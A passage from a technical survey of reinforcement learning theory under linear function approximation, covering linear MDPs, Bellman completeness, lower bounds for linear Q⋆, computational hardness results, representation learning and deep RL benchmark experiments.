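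| Measure, up to logarithms | Tabular | Linear MDP | Linear mixture MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman rank | S | d | no useful bound |
| Witness rank | S | d | no useful bound |
| Bilinear dimension | SA | d | d |
| Eluder dimension | SA | d | d |
| Bellman-eluder dimension | SA | d | no useful bound |
| Decision-estimation coefficient | H²SA/γ | H²d/γ | H²d/γ |

### Local and global optimism

UCB-VI, LSVI-UCB and UCRL-VTR use local optimism, adding bonuses that raise the estimate at every state and action. OLIVE and BiLin-UCB use global optimism. They keep all candidates consistent with the data and pick the one with the highest value at the starting state. That candidate's values at other states may be too low.

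Global optimism needs weaker assumptions than bonus-based optimism because it only backs up functions from its own class, so the regression never has to represent the backup of a bonus. It also avoids the union bound that adds a factor of √d to LSVI-UCB's regret bound.

GOLF, the algorithm in *Bellman Eluder Dimension*, is also globally optimistic. It keeps a candidate f if, at every step h, fₕ fits the targets r + max fₕ₊₁ almost as well as the best function in the class. The comparison with the best fit cancels the noise in the targets, but it requires Bellman completeness, which OLIVE does not need. In a linear MDP, GOLF's regret is of order d√(H⁴K), the same as ELEANOR's and a factor of √H above the lower bound.

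OLIVE needs a lot of computation because it goes through all N candidates. A grid with 100 values for each of 10 weights contains 10²⁰ of them. Backward induction doesn't help, because each constraint concerns an average over many states, so the learner can't choose each state's value separately. Dann, Agarwal and colleagues (2018) proved in *On Oracle-Efficient PAC RL with Rich Observations* that OLIVE's optimization problem is NP-hard even in the tabular setting, where UCB-VI plans in polynomial time. In the two linear settings, the bonus replaces this search with a formula for each state-action pair, so the learner can plan backwards, though in linear mixtures this is fast only if the averages over next states are easy to compute.

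Researchers routinely check whether a new framework recovers the standard settings. *Bilinear Classes* compares frameworks on a list of models that includes all three, and *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* includes both linear settings among its basic examples. Recovering a setting usually means proving some polynomial bound for it. For example, with d = H = 10 and ε = 1, BiLin-UCB's bound of d³H⁶/ε² is a billion episodes in either linear setting, 10,000 times the leading term of the best specialized algorithms. VOQL comes closer to combining generality with the optimal rate, but it assumes Bellman completeness and a small version of the eluder dimension, so the classes known to satisfy its conditions are mostly close to linear.

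## What happens under weaker linear assumptions

A linear MDP restricts every transition probability, although LSVI-UCB only ever averages value functions over next states. Three weaker assumptions restrict only value functions:

- Linear Bellman completeness: the Bellman backup of every linear function of φ is again linear in φ.
- Linear Q^π: the Q-function of every policy π is linear in φ.
- Linear Q⋆: the optimal Q-function is linear in φ.

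Every linear MDP satisfies Bellman completeness, linear Q^π and linear Q⋆. Completeness and linear Q^π each imply linear Q⋆, but neither implies the other.

### Linear Bellman completeness

Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions*, require linear rewards and, for every step and every weight vector w, a vector w′ such that

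E[ maxₐ′ φ(s′,a′)ᵀw | s,a ] = φ(s,a)ᵀw′ for all s and a.

The linear quadratic regulator is the standard example that is not a linear MDP. In its simplest form the state and the action are real numbers, the next state is s + a plus noise of variance σ², and the reward is −s² − a². Take the features (1, s², sa, a²). A linear function of these features is a quadratic, say

c − ps² − 2qsa − ra², with r > 0.

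Its maximum over a is c − ms², with m = p − q²/r. The average of this maximum over next states is c − mσ² − m(s + a)², which is linear in the same four features. If r is negative, the maximum is infinite, so completeness holds only for a convex subset of the weight vectors, as Wu, Sekhari and colleagues (2025) point out in *Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics*. With Gaussian noise, the regulator is not a linear MDP for any finite number of features, for the same reason as the Gaussian example in the section on linear mixtures.

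An even smaller example has two actions at the first step, A and B, both with features (½, ½). The second step has three states, left, middle and right, each with one action, and their features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Action A always leads to the middle state, while B leads to the left or right state with equal probability. Any linear function of the features has the same average after A as after B, so completeness holds. But this is not a linear MDP, because A and B have identical features and reach the middle state with different probabilities, 1 and 0.

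### Value iteration with a simulator

Completeness is enough for least-squares value iteration without a bonus, provided the data cover all feature directions. With a simulator, the learner can arrange this by choosing what to sample. For any set of d-dimensional feature vectors there is a distribution ρ over the set, called a G-optimal design, such that

xᵀ(E[zzᵀ])⁻¹x ≤ d for every x in the set, with z drawn from ρ.

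*An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) derives this from Kiefer and Wolfowitz's 1960 theorem. For a table with one-hot features, ρ is the uniform distribution over state-action pairs.

At each step, the learner draws N state-action pairs from ρ and uses the simulator to sample one next state for each. The Gram matrix is about N·E[zzᵀ], so the uncertainty norm is at most √(d/N) at every state-action pair. If the learner uses fresh samples at each step, V̂ₕ₊₁ does not depend on the samples from step h, and the self-normalized bound applies with β of order H√d. Each regression is therefore accurate to about Hd/√N everywhere. These errors add up over the episode, and the resulting policy loses at most about 2H²d/√N. With d = H = 10, the learner needs around 4 million samples per step to bring this bound down to 1,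 ignoring logarithms.

The learner also doesn't have to cap its estimates at H, because they are accurate everywhere and stay close to the true range. Capping would be a problem because a capped linear function is no longer linear, so completeness guarantees nothing about its backup.

### Why bonuses fail online

An online learner can't sample from ρ, so it must explore unfamiliar feature directions itself. LSVI-UCB does this by adding the bonus β·u. The uncertainty norm u is the square root of a quadratic form, so it isn't linear in φ. This doesn't matter in a linear MDP, where every bounded function has a linear backup. Completeness guarantees a linear backup only for Q-functions linear in φ, so it doesn't cover Q-functions that include the bonus.

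In the example with actions A and B, suppose that the learner has no data at the second step and λ = 1. The bonus is β in the left and right states but only 0.71β in the middle state, so the average bonus at the next step is 0.71β after A and β after B. The two actions have the same features, so regression predicts the same value for both. If most of the data come from A, the prediction for B is too low by nearly 0.29β, and more data at the first step do not fix this. The estimate for B may then fall below its true value, in which case the optimism argument fails.

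Global optimism avoids this problem because it adds no bonuses. ELEANOR, GOLF and OLIVE use it and learn under linear Bellman completeness from polynomially many episodes, according to Golowich and Moitra. But the target at each step contains a maximum over actions that depends on the next step's weights, so the set of weights consistent with the data is not convex, and nobody knows how to search it efficiently.

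### Efficient algorithms with extra conditions

Nobody knows whether there is an online algorithm for linear Bellman completeness in general whose number of episodes and running time are both polynomial in d, H and 1/ε. Several papers give such an algorithm under an additional condition.

FRANCIS, which Zanette and colleagues published in 2020, needs every feature direction to be reachable under some policy. In a tabular MDP, this means that every state has some policy that reaches it with a probability that isn't too small.

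Golowich and Moitra's algorithm needs no such condition and allows random transitions. It uses (HdA/ε)^O(A) episodes and a similar amount of computation. This is polynomial for a constant number of actions, but the exponent grows with A, so the result is of little use for problems with dozens of actions. The algorithm also assumes that the weight vectors of all value functions have at most polynomial length.

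Wu and colleagues object to this last assumption because backups can lengthen weight vectors even in the tabular setting. Suppose S states at the first step all lead to one state with reward 1. With one-hot features, the weight vector at the second step has a single 1, so its length is 1. The backed-up vector has a 1 for each of the S states, so its length is √S. Over many steps the length can grow exponentially. It can also be large in a single step. If a state-action pair has a feature vector of length 0.1 and a value of 0.99, the weight vector must have length at least 9.9.

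Their own algorithm assumes deterministic transitions instead, though the starting state and the rewards may be random and the action set may be infinite. If each state-action pair always leads to the same next state, the learner can compute the backup of a given function exactly at every pair it has visited, and hence at every pair whose features are linear combinations of those. It adds random noise to its weights only in the remaining directions. The noise makes the estimates optimistic often enough, and it can't disturb what the learner already knows. Each time an episode leaves the span of past features at some step, the span grows by a dimension, which can happen at most d times per step. The regret is

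Õ(d²√(H³K) + √(d⁵H⁵)),

or about 10 million episodes for d = H = 10 and ε = 1. The drawback is that the algorithm needs a subroutine that maximizes a linear function over the features of all state-action pairs, including pairs it has never seen.

Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo (2026), in *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions*, removed this requirement. Their algorithm only needs to find the best action in a given state, which is easy when there are finitely many actions. It works in two phases:

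1. For each step, find policies that together reach every relevant feature direction. The learner invents a reward that pays for moving in a direction θ it has not covered, and plans for that reward. Because the regressions are exact, the resulting policy goes as far in direction θ as any policy can. If even this policy almost never leaves the known subspace, and the same holds for all uncovered directions, the subspace is complete.
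2. Estimate the reward weights by ridge regression on data from a similar set of policies, then plan as if the estimated rewards were the true ones.

The second phase never regresses on a sum of random rewards, so it works even with long weight vectors. Only the weights of the immediate rewards must have bounded length, as in a linear MDP. But the second phase alone takes at least on the order of d⁵H³/ε² episodes, or 100 million in the example. In the July 2026 version of the paper, Mhammedi and colleagues still list the case of random transitions with many actions as open.

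### Linear Q-functions for every policy

Adding a feature can destroy completeness, because it enlarges the set of linear functions, and all of their backups have to be linear too. In the example with A and B, adding a feature that is 1 in the middle state and 0 in the others would destroy completeness unless the features of A and B also changed. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites this problem as a reason to look for an alternative to completeness.

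Linear Q^π doesn't have this problem, because a Q-function that is linear in some features remains linear if there are more of them. It asks for a weight vector θₕ^π with

Qₕ^π(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀθₕ^π for all s and a,

for every policy π and every step h. Ke and colleagues give a three-state example that satisfies this but isn't complete. Two actions in the first state have the same features but lead to two different states, each with a feature of its own. If those two states pay the same reward, every policy has linear Q-functions. But the linear function that equals 1 in one of the states and 0 in the other has a backup of 1 for one action and 0 for the other, and a linear function can't distinguish the two actions.

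Conversely, the linear quadratic regulator satisfies completeness with quadratic features, but not all of its policies have Q-functions that are linear in those features. For example, the policy that plays a = s² has an expected cost with a term in s⁴, so its Q-function is not quadratic. Completeness guarantees linear Q-functions only for policies that are greedy with respect to linear functions.

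With a simulator, learning is again easy. The learner works backward from the last step. At each step, it samples state-action pairs from a G-optimal design and plays each episode to the end with the policy it has already chosen for the later steps. It then regresses the total rewards on the features and picks the greedy action. Because the regression targets are observed returns rather than value estimates, this method doesn't need the linear function class to be closed under Bellman backups.

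In online learning, a return collected earlier reflects the actions the learner took then in later states, where it may now act differently. The learner can't rely on collecting a new return from the same state, since it may never see that state again. Weisz and colleagues showed in 2023 that polynomially many episodes are nevertheless enough, even with random transitions, but their algorithm searches a complicated set of candidates and isn't computationally efficient. An algorithm that Mhammedi published in 2025 replaces the search with a classification subroutine, which Ke and colleagues note can itself be NP-hard.

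Frozen Policy Iteration is the first efficient online algorithm for this setting. It assumes deterministic transitions but allows random starting states and rewards. Call a state-action pair covered if its uncertainty norm is below a threshold. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. In a state where some action is uncovered, play an uncovered action. Elsewhere, play the action with the highest estimated value.
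2. After the episode, find the last step at which the learner played an uncovered action. Record the total reward from that step onward as a regression target for that pair, and discard the rest of the episode.
3. Once all actions in a state are covered, freeze the policy there.

After the recorded step, the episode passes only through states where the policy is frozen. Since the transitions are deterministic, every later policy follows the same path from the recorded pair, so the target stays valid. The elliptical potential lemma limits how many uncovered pairs the learner can record, and in all other episodes the learner plays almost optimally.

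The regret is Õ(√(d²H⁶K)), which corresponds to 100 million episodes in the usual example. When H = 1, this is the optimal rate for linear bandits. Assuming deterministic transitions is less restrictive than it sounds, because in common control benchmarks such as CartPole, randomness comes mainly from the starting state. No efficient online algorithm is known yet for random transitions.

### When only the optimal Q-function is linear

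The weakest assumption is that Q⋆ₕ(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀθ⋆ for an unknown θ⋆. In ordinary regression, a number of noisy observations proportional to d is enough to estimate such a function well. For years it was unclear whether the same was true in reinforcement learning, until *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) proved that reinforcement learning can require exponentially many samples under this assumption.

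The construction uses the fact that the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space can grow exponentially with its dimension. In d − 1 dimensions, there are exp(γ²(d − 1)/8) unit vectors whose pairwise inner products lie between −γ and γ. For γ = 1/5 and d = 8,001, this gives e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷, vectors.

Each vector vₐ belongs to one action, and one action a⋆ is the secret. For γ = 1/5 the game works like this:

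- The learner starts at the root of a tree. Any action other than a⋆ leads one level down and pays nothing.
- Playing a⋆ pays a reward immediately and ends the game. The reward is about 0.53 at the root and roughly halves with every level.
- Playing the same action twice ends the game without a reward.
- At the last level, an action other than a⋆ pays 1 with probability below ε = 2^(−H)/3, and 0 otherwise.

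The best strategy is to play a⋆ first. Any other first action has value at most 0.27, because the learner can then collect only the smaller reward further down.

The optimal Q-function has the form

Q⋆ₕ(s,a) = ε·[ cₕ + 2^(H−h+1)·σ(s,a)·vₐᵀv_a⋆ ],

where the learner knows cₕ and σ(s,a). This is linear in d known features, with unknown weights ε·(1, v_a⋆). The hard part is to choose features that satisfy the Bellman equation without revealing the secret. After action a in state s, the new state assigns each action a′ the scale

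σ(sa,a′) = 2σ(s,a)·vₐᵀvₐ′ + 0.6,

which always lies between 0.2 and 1. With this choice, and with cₕ = cₕ₊₁ + 0.6·2^(H−h), the value of a in s equals the value of a′ in the new state if a′ happens to be the secret. The equation holds for every possible secret at once, so the same features fit all of the games.

Until the learner plays a⋆, the only clues are the last-level rewards, and almost all of them are 0. So the learner must either try a large share of the actions or take on the order of 2^H samples at the last level. A simulator that can jump to any state doesn't help. Any algorithm that always gets within about 0.07 of the optimum needs at least

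min( e^Ω(d), Ω(2^H) )

calls. For d = 8,001 and H = 60, the proof gives about 10¹⁶.

The construction needs noise in the last-level rewards, because their expected values are linear in v_a⋆ and about d noiseless rewards would reveal the secret. Wen and Van Roy showed in 2013 that a learner makes only about d mistakes when both transitions and rewards are deterministic. All transitions in the tree are deterministic, so deterministic transitions alone don't make learning feasible under linear Q⋆, though they do under completeness and linear Q^π. Learning is feasible when the horizon is short, since Weisz and colleagues prove that value iteration with a simulator needs about H⁵d^(H+1)/ε² samples, which is polynomial in d when H is fixed.

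### A clear gap helps only with a simulator

At the last level of the tree, the secret action is better than the others by an exponentially small amount. This raises the question of whether learning becomes easy if the best action beats the second-best by a constant Δ in every state.

With a simulator, the gap Δ makes sample-efficient learning possible. At the last step, the learner estimates Q⋆ from a G-optimal design until every error is below Δ/2, so the greedy action is optimal in every state. One step earlier, it follows this optimal policy for the rest of each episode, so the returns are unbiased samples of Q⋆ and it can repeat the procedure. The gap prevents errors from accumulating, since the policy used for later steps is always optimal. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, d²H²/Δ² samples per step are enough.

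Wang and colleagues proved that an online learner still needs exponentially many episodes. Their construction has one state for each action and a terminal state, and one of the actions is secret. Any other action leads to its own state with probability between 1/6 and 1/2, and otherwise to the terminal state. The secret action is better than every other action by at least 1/24 in every non-terminal state. Rewards before the last step contain no information about which action is secret unless the learner plays it. The last-step rewards are informative, but an online learner reaches that step with probability at most 2^(−(H−1)), whereas a learner with a simulator can start there.

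In tabular MDPs, online learning needs no more samples than learning with a simulator, up to constants and logarithms, but under linear Q⋆ with a constant gap it needs exponentially more. Wang and colleagues show that this remains true even if every state is easy to reach under some policy. Their construction can be changed so that the secret action leads to a state from which all the others are reachable, but a learner that doesn't know the secret action can't use this. A learner can succeed if the features have a well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian, under every policy.

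Both constructions need exponentially many actions, but Weisz, Szepesvári and György (2021), in *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs*, proved an exponential lower bound with only about min(d^(1/4), H^(1/2)) actions. They also showed that polynomially many simulator calls are enough when the number of actions is constant and transitions are deterministic. They left open the case of random transitions with few actions.

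### Few samples but too much computation

*Bilinear Classes* shows that polynomially many episodes suffice to learn a near-optimal policy if Q⋆ is linear in known state-action features, V⋆ is linear in known state features, and the learner knows the features of all states in advance. But *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Kane and colleagues, proves that no algorithm can solve this problem in polynomial time unless NP = RP, meaning that randomized algorithms can quickly solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. This holds even with two actions and deterministic transitions, as long as the rewards are random.

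The proof turns the 3-SAT problem into an MDP. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses with three true-or-false variables each, and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of the variables satisfies all clauses. In the MDP, each state is an assignment w of the v variables. The learner picks a variable from the first unsatisfied clause and flips it. It receives a reward when it reaches the satisfying assignment w⋆ or when the episode ends, and the expected reward depends on how many variables still differ from w⋆. That number is linear in w, so a polynomial of degree q in it is linear in the products of up to q entries of w, which are the features. A learner that quickly finds a good policy therefore also finds w⋆.

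The rewards stay uninformative only for a quasi-polynomial number of episodes, so the argument can't prove a stronger bound. Kane, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, redesigned the game to make the final rewards exponentially rare. With three actions, they obtained a lower bound on running time of

exp( Ω̃(min(d^(1/4), H^(1/4))) ),

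where Ω̃ hides logarithmic factors. The best known algorithms take time exp(Õ(min(d, √H))).

This result rests on a stronger assumption, the randomized exponential time hypothesis, which states that for some constant c > 0, no randomized algorithm can decide 3-SAT with v variables in time 2^(cv). The hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a deterministic algorithm that is faster than 2^(cv) for every c > 0, with a proof in Lean. This refutes the randomized hypothesis too, because a deterministic algorithm is a randomized algorithm that never errs. OpenAI also refuted the hypothesis. Kane and colleagues' theorem is still correct as an implication from the hypothesis.

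Most of the bound can probably be recovered from a weaker conjecture. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), the new algorithm runs in time 2^O(n·log log n/√log n), so its exponent is only slightly smaller than n. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) argue that the older and weaker Satisfiability Hypothesis, which rules out 3-SAT algorithms that run in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε > 0, is still plausible. The reduction of Kane and colleagues turns v variables into an MDP with d and H of about v⁴, so this hypothesis should still rule out learners that run in time exp(min(d,H)^(1/4−ε)). The hypothesis would have to hold for randomized algorithms too, whereas *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) states it for deterministic ones.

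The new 3-SAT algorithm doesn't make reinforcement learning any faster, because the reduction only turns fast learning algorithms into fast 3-SAT algorithms. The 2022 result doesn't assume the exponential time hypothesis, so polynomial-time learning with linear Q⋆ and V⋆ is still impossible unless NP = RP.

*Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (2025) studies a case between linear Q⋆ and linear Q^π, in which only the policies in a given class have linear Q-functions. It proves that this case is computationally hard by a polynomial-time reduction from a version of MAX-3-SAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses of a formula as possible. The reduction turns a formula with n variables into an MDP with on the order of n³ features. No such hardness result is known for linear Bellman completeness or for linear Q^π, where all policies have linear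 Q-functions, so efficient algorithms for these two settings may still exist.

| What is linear in φ | Example that the stricter assumptions exclude | With a simulator | Online: episodes | Online: computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitions and rewards (linear MDP) | | Polynomial, efficient | Polynomial | Efficient |
| Backups of linear functions (completeness) | Linear quadratic regulator | Polynomial, efficient | Polynomial | Efficient with few actions, reachable features or deterministic transitions; otherwise open |
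| Q^π for every policy | Two actions with equal features and equal returns but different next states | Polynomial, efficient | Polynomial | Efficient with deterministic transitions; otherwise open |
| Q⋆ and V⋆ | Assignment game built from 3-SAT | Polynomial if all features are known, but not efficient unless NP = RP | Polynomial if all features are known | Not efficient unless NP = RP |
| Q⋆ only | Secret action in a tree | Exponential; polynomial with a constant gap | Exponential, even with a constant gap | Efficient if transitions and rewards are both deterministic |

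## How many real problems fit these models

Learning is efficient in every linear MDP, but the guarantees are useful only when the feature dimension d is small, and in many familiar problems it can't be.

### Few next states mean many features

Let U be the largest number of next states that any single state-action pair can lead to. Lee and Oh (2024), in *Demystifying Linear MDPs and Novel Dynamics Aggregation Framework*, prove that a linear MDP with S states, each reachable from some state-action pair, has

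d ≥ ⌊S/U⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down.

The proof looks at the transition law as a table with one row per state-action pair and one column per next state. In a linear MDP every row is a combination of the same d measures, so at most d rows can be linearly independent. It is therefore enough to find S/U independent rows:

1. Pick any row. It covers at most U states, meaning that at most U of its entries are positive.
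2. If some state is still uncovered, pick a row that leads to it.
3. Repeat until the chosen rows cover all S states.

Each new row is positive in a column where all the earlier rows are zero, so it can't be a linear combination of them. Each row covers at most U states, so the procedure picks at least S/U rows.

In a gridworld where the agent moves to a neighboring cell or stays put, each state-action pair can lead to at most U = 5 next states, so the feature dimension d must be at least S/5, where S is the number of states. A 100 by 100 grid therefore needs at least 2,000 features. If the moves are deterministic, U is 1 and the transition law needs d = S, or 10,000 features. One-hot features for five actions would number 50,000, so in this case the linear model reduces the number of features by a factor of five at most.

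The true d can be much larger than S/U. In the simplified river chain with six states, a stroke leads to at most two states, so the theorem gives d ≥ 3. Swimming left always works, so each of the states 0 to 4 has a transition row that puts probability 1 on it. Swimming right in state 5 stays there, which gives a sixth such row. These six rows are linearly independent, so d is at least 6.

For Go, Lee and Oh assume about 10⁴⁰⁰ positions with fewer than 19² successors each, which implies a feature dimension d of more than 10³⁹⁷. There are actually about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so the lower bound on d falls to around 6 × 10¹⁶⁷, which is still impractically large.

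If there are infinitely many states and each action can reach at most a finite number U of them, no finite number of features d is enough. This rules out any robot simulator without noise. For noisy continuous problems with p state variables, Lee and Oh state the bound d > 2ᵖ·Vol(S)/Vol(U) − 1, where Vol(U) is the largest volume that one action can reach. This bound is wrong. If every action leads to a uniform draw from the whole space, one feature is enough, but the formula requires more than 2ᵖ − 1. The error is in the proof, which turns a factor of 2⁻ᵖ into 2ᵖ. Applying the row-picking argument directly to volumes gives d ≥ Vol(S)/Vol(U). If the noise confines the next value of each of ten state variables to a tenth of its range, d is at least 10¹⁰.

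The regret bounds for linear MDPs remain correct, as Lee and Oh point out. The bound √(d³H⁴K) contains no S, but d may grow with S. The earlier estimate of 270 million episodes for the problem with 30 on/off switches assumed d = 30, which is possible only if some action can lead to at least 36 million different states. If each action changes at most one switch, it can lead to at most 31 states, and d is at least 35 million. The formula d³H⁴/ε² then gives about 4 × 10²⁶ episodes, compared with 4 trillion for the tabular method.

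In the problems that do fit, next states are fresh draws from a few broad distributions, like the patient records in the earlier example. The theorem also applies only to linear transitions. The linear quadratic regulator has infinitely many states but satisfies linear Bellman completeness with four features.

Lee and Oh's own remedy is an algorithm that divides the state space into sub-problems, such as the rooms of a building, and learns one model for all rooms that work the same way. With N kinds of room and d′ features for each kind, the regret is of order √(d′³H⁴NK), plus a term for the differences between rooms that the algorithm treats as identical. In a building with 100 identical rooms of 25 cells and deterministic moves, d is 2,500. A single room needs about 30 features, so the cubed dimension falls from about 16 billion to about 27,000.

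### Linear mixtures escape the bound if the learner knows enough

The S/U bound does not apply to linear mixture MDPs, because their features also depend on the next state. Suppose a robot on a grid moves as intended with an unknown probability p and otherwise stays put. Its dynamics are a mixture of two laws the learner knows, "always moves" and "never moves", so d is 2 for a grid of any size, even if p = 1 and the transitions are deterministic.

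However, the learner must know the map. If an unknown wall might block any move, every state-action pair needs its own weight, and d is again about SA. In Go, by contrast, the rules are known exactly, so against a known opponent there is nothing to learn and the only difficulty is planning. A small U makes planning slightly easier, since an average over next states has only U terms, but a full sweep still visits every state.

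### When the learner doesn't know the features

A linear MDP learner also needs to know φ, and Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2023), in *Exploring and Learning in Sparse Linear MDPs without Computationally Intractable Oracles*, ask where such features are supposed to come from. Theorists have studied several models in which the learner has to find them:

- In a **low-rank MDP**, the transition law is φ(s,a)ᵀμ(s′) as before, but the learner knows neither φ nor μ. It only has a class of candidates that contains them.
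- In a **block MDP**, the world has a small number of hidden states, and each observation can come from only one of them. The earlier robot with camera images of a grid is an example. This is a low-rank MDP with one-hot features, one for each hidden state and action.
- In a **sparse linear MDP**, the learner has a long list of d features, of which only k matter, and it doesn't know which.

In a block MDP, the S/U bound can allow a small d even when observations are rich. A camera can produce a huge number of images, but a huge number of them come from each grid cell, so S/U is roughly the number of cells. The bound rules out a small d when there are many hidden states, as in Go.

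Uehara, Zhang and Sun (2021), in *Representation Learning for Online and Offline RL in Low-rank MDPs*, give an algorithm for low-rank MDPs called REP-UCB, which learns features by maximum likelihood and then uses them to compute a bonus. The best current guarantee for an algorithm of this kind belongs to Opt-AC, from Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Computational Barrier*. Each iteration works as follows:

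1. Choose the candidate model (φ̂, μ̂) under which the transitions seen so far are most likely, at least approximately.
2. Compute a bonus from the uncertainty norm, as LSVI-UCB does, but with the learned features φ̂.
3. Plan backwards inside the learned model, with the bonus added to the reward and every value capped at the number of steps left. At each step, use regression on simulated transitions to estimate the value of each action, then pick the best one.
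4. Play H − 1 new episodes in the real environment. Episode j follows the new policy before step j and takes uniformly random actions at steps j and j + 1.

After the last iteration, the algorithm returns one of its policies at random. With high probability this policy is within ε of the best after about

H⁵d³A²·log|Θ|/ε²

episodes, where |Θ| is the number of candidate models. For d = H = 10, A = 4, ε = 1 and a million candidates, this is about 22 billion. LSVI-UCB needs 10 million by the formula d³H⁴/ε², so not knowing the features multiplies the number of episodes by about 2,200. If the candidates are neural networks with a million 32-bit weights, log|Θ| is 22 million, and the bound rises to 3.5 × 10¹⁶.

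The factor A² comes from the random actions. A linear MDP learner can use φ to identify actions that behave alike, but here the learner has to try them. Some dependence on A is unavoidable, since the known lower bound is of order HdA/ε². In the example this lower bound is only 400 episodes, so a large gap remains between the upper and lower bounds.

Opt-AC's bound is smaller than REP-UCB's by a factor of H²d, and the bound in *FLAMBE* grows like 1/ε¹⁰. Opt-AC also needs less computation. Its subroutines only fit models and evaluate policies by regression, while the earlier algorithms assume a routine that finds the optimal policy in a learned model. But the theorem assumes that the learner can simulate every learned model and can sample state-action pairs that cover those the optimal policy visits in each one.

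Engineers who don't know the right features often include every feature that might be useful, and sparse linear MDPs formalize this practice. Adding features keeps the transitions linear, though it can break Bellman completeness, and it increases the feature dimension d. With a million candidate features, d³ is 10¹⁸.

The algorithm POEM, by Golowich and colleagues, needs a number of episodes polynomial in k, A, H, 1/ε and log d, and runs in time polynomial in d. For a million features, log d is about 14. POEM builds, one step at a time, a small set of policies that together reach nearly every state about as often as any policy can. To plan these policies, it solves a convex optimization problem to find an "emulator", a short list of estimated transitions accurate enough to compute the Bellman backups it needs. Earlier algorithms for sparse linear MDPs assumed that a policy, or even every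 policy, already produced well-spread features, so they hardly had to explore.

POEM also learns block MDPs if a shallow decision tree can compute the hidden state from the observation. The number of samples is then polynomial in the size of the tree, and the running time is slightly more than polynomial.

### Neural networks that learn linear-MDP features

Deep learning researchers have turned the same factorization into practical algorithms, usually through contrastive learning. A network receives a state, an action and several candidate next states, only one of which followed. It learns a score φ(s,a)ᵀμ(s′) that is higher for the true next state than for the others. The learner then freezes φ and trains a value function on top of it.

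*Spectral Representation-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared four such methods on 27 simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with five runs of a million frames per task. All four were built on the TD3 algorithm and did better than TD3 alone, especially on the difficult humanoid and dog robots. Speder, the one that uses the linear form φᵀμ directly, generally did worst of the four, and the two energy-based methods did best. The energy-based methods put φ through sine and cosine functions and another trainable layer before predicting values, so their value functions are not linear in φ.

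Gao and colleagues suggest that using finitely many linear features loses information. The S/U theorem predicts this, because the suite's physics simulator is deterministic and so cannot be represented exactly as a linear MDP with finitely many features.

On eight tasks with camera input, the two energy-based methods performed about as well as leading model-based algorithms and took much less time to train.

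*Factorized Spectral Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and Li, 2026) changes the features. Its method, FaStR, trains separate networks for the state and the action and multiplies their outputs entry by entry. The table shows average returns over eight runs, out of a possible 1,000. SAC and TD7 are model-free methods, TD-MPC2 plans with a learned model, and CTRL-SR is the contrastive method from Gao and colleagues' comparison.

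| Task (number of action variables) | SAC | TD7 | TD-MPC2 | CTRL-SR | FaStR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run (6) | 885 | 909 | 933 | 898 | 899 |
| Quadruped Run (12) | 884 | 875 | 919 | 910 | 941 |
| Humanoid Walk (21) | 229 | 334 | 589 | 394 | 591 |
| Dog Run (38) | 67 | 172 | 181 | 505 | 538 |

Learned features made the biggest difference on Dog Run, where both contrastive methods scored more than twice as high as the other methods. FaStR clearly beat CTRL-SR on the humanoid but did worse on two of seven additional tasks with few action variables.

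Separate networks also help when the controls change. Wu and Li shuffled or damaged the humanoid's actuators, froze the state network and retrained the rest. The walking return was 394, the same as for a CTRL-SR agent retrained from scratch.

These results support the idea that features which predict the next state are good features for values, but they are weak evidence for the theory's sample bounds. In Wu and Li's bound, the error shrinks with the number of samples n like n^(−1/D), where D is the larger of the state and action dimensions. The dog has 223 state variables, so under this bound halving the error would take 2²²³ times as many samples.

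The exploration bonus has had mixed results. Huang and colleagues added learned features to SAC and then a bonus, with four runs per task. On HalfCheetah, the features raised the score from 4,994 to 6,152, and the bonus raised it to 6,454. On Ant, the features raised it from 2,081 to 2,701, but the bonus lowered it to 1,910. Scores varied by several hundred points between runs, so neither effect of the bonus is certain.

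Many of these papers run experiments with a different algorithm from the one in their theorem. For example, *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) analyzes a min-max procedure for learning features under safety-style constraints but uses contrastive learning instead in its experiments.

### Do the bounds predict how deep reinforcement learning performs?

Checking whether sample bounds match practice requires calculating them for real benchmarks, which takes a complete table of states and transitions. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, built such tables for 155 deterministic environments: 67 from Atari games, 55 from Procgen and 33 from MiniGrid. The number of states ranges from tens to tens of millions, and episodes last 10 to 200 steps. They ran two standard deep learning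 algorithms, PPO and DQN, for five million steps on each environment. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 environments and DQN in 117.

Both algorithms explore mostly at random, which takes exponentially many steps in the worst case. The tables show why this often works. In 104 of the 155 environments, an agent can act optimally by choosing the action that would have the highest value if all later actions were random. PPO solved 80 of these 104 environments, but only 15 of the other 51.

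In a 200-step episode of the river chain, a swimmer who moves at random reaches state 5 only about one time in five. Early in the episode, however, swimming right from state 0 and then moving at random is worth about 0.003 more than swimming left first. Acting greedily on the values of random play therefore gives the correct action, but a learner would need hundreds of thousands of episodes to detect such a small difference.

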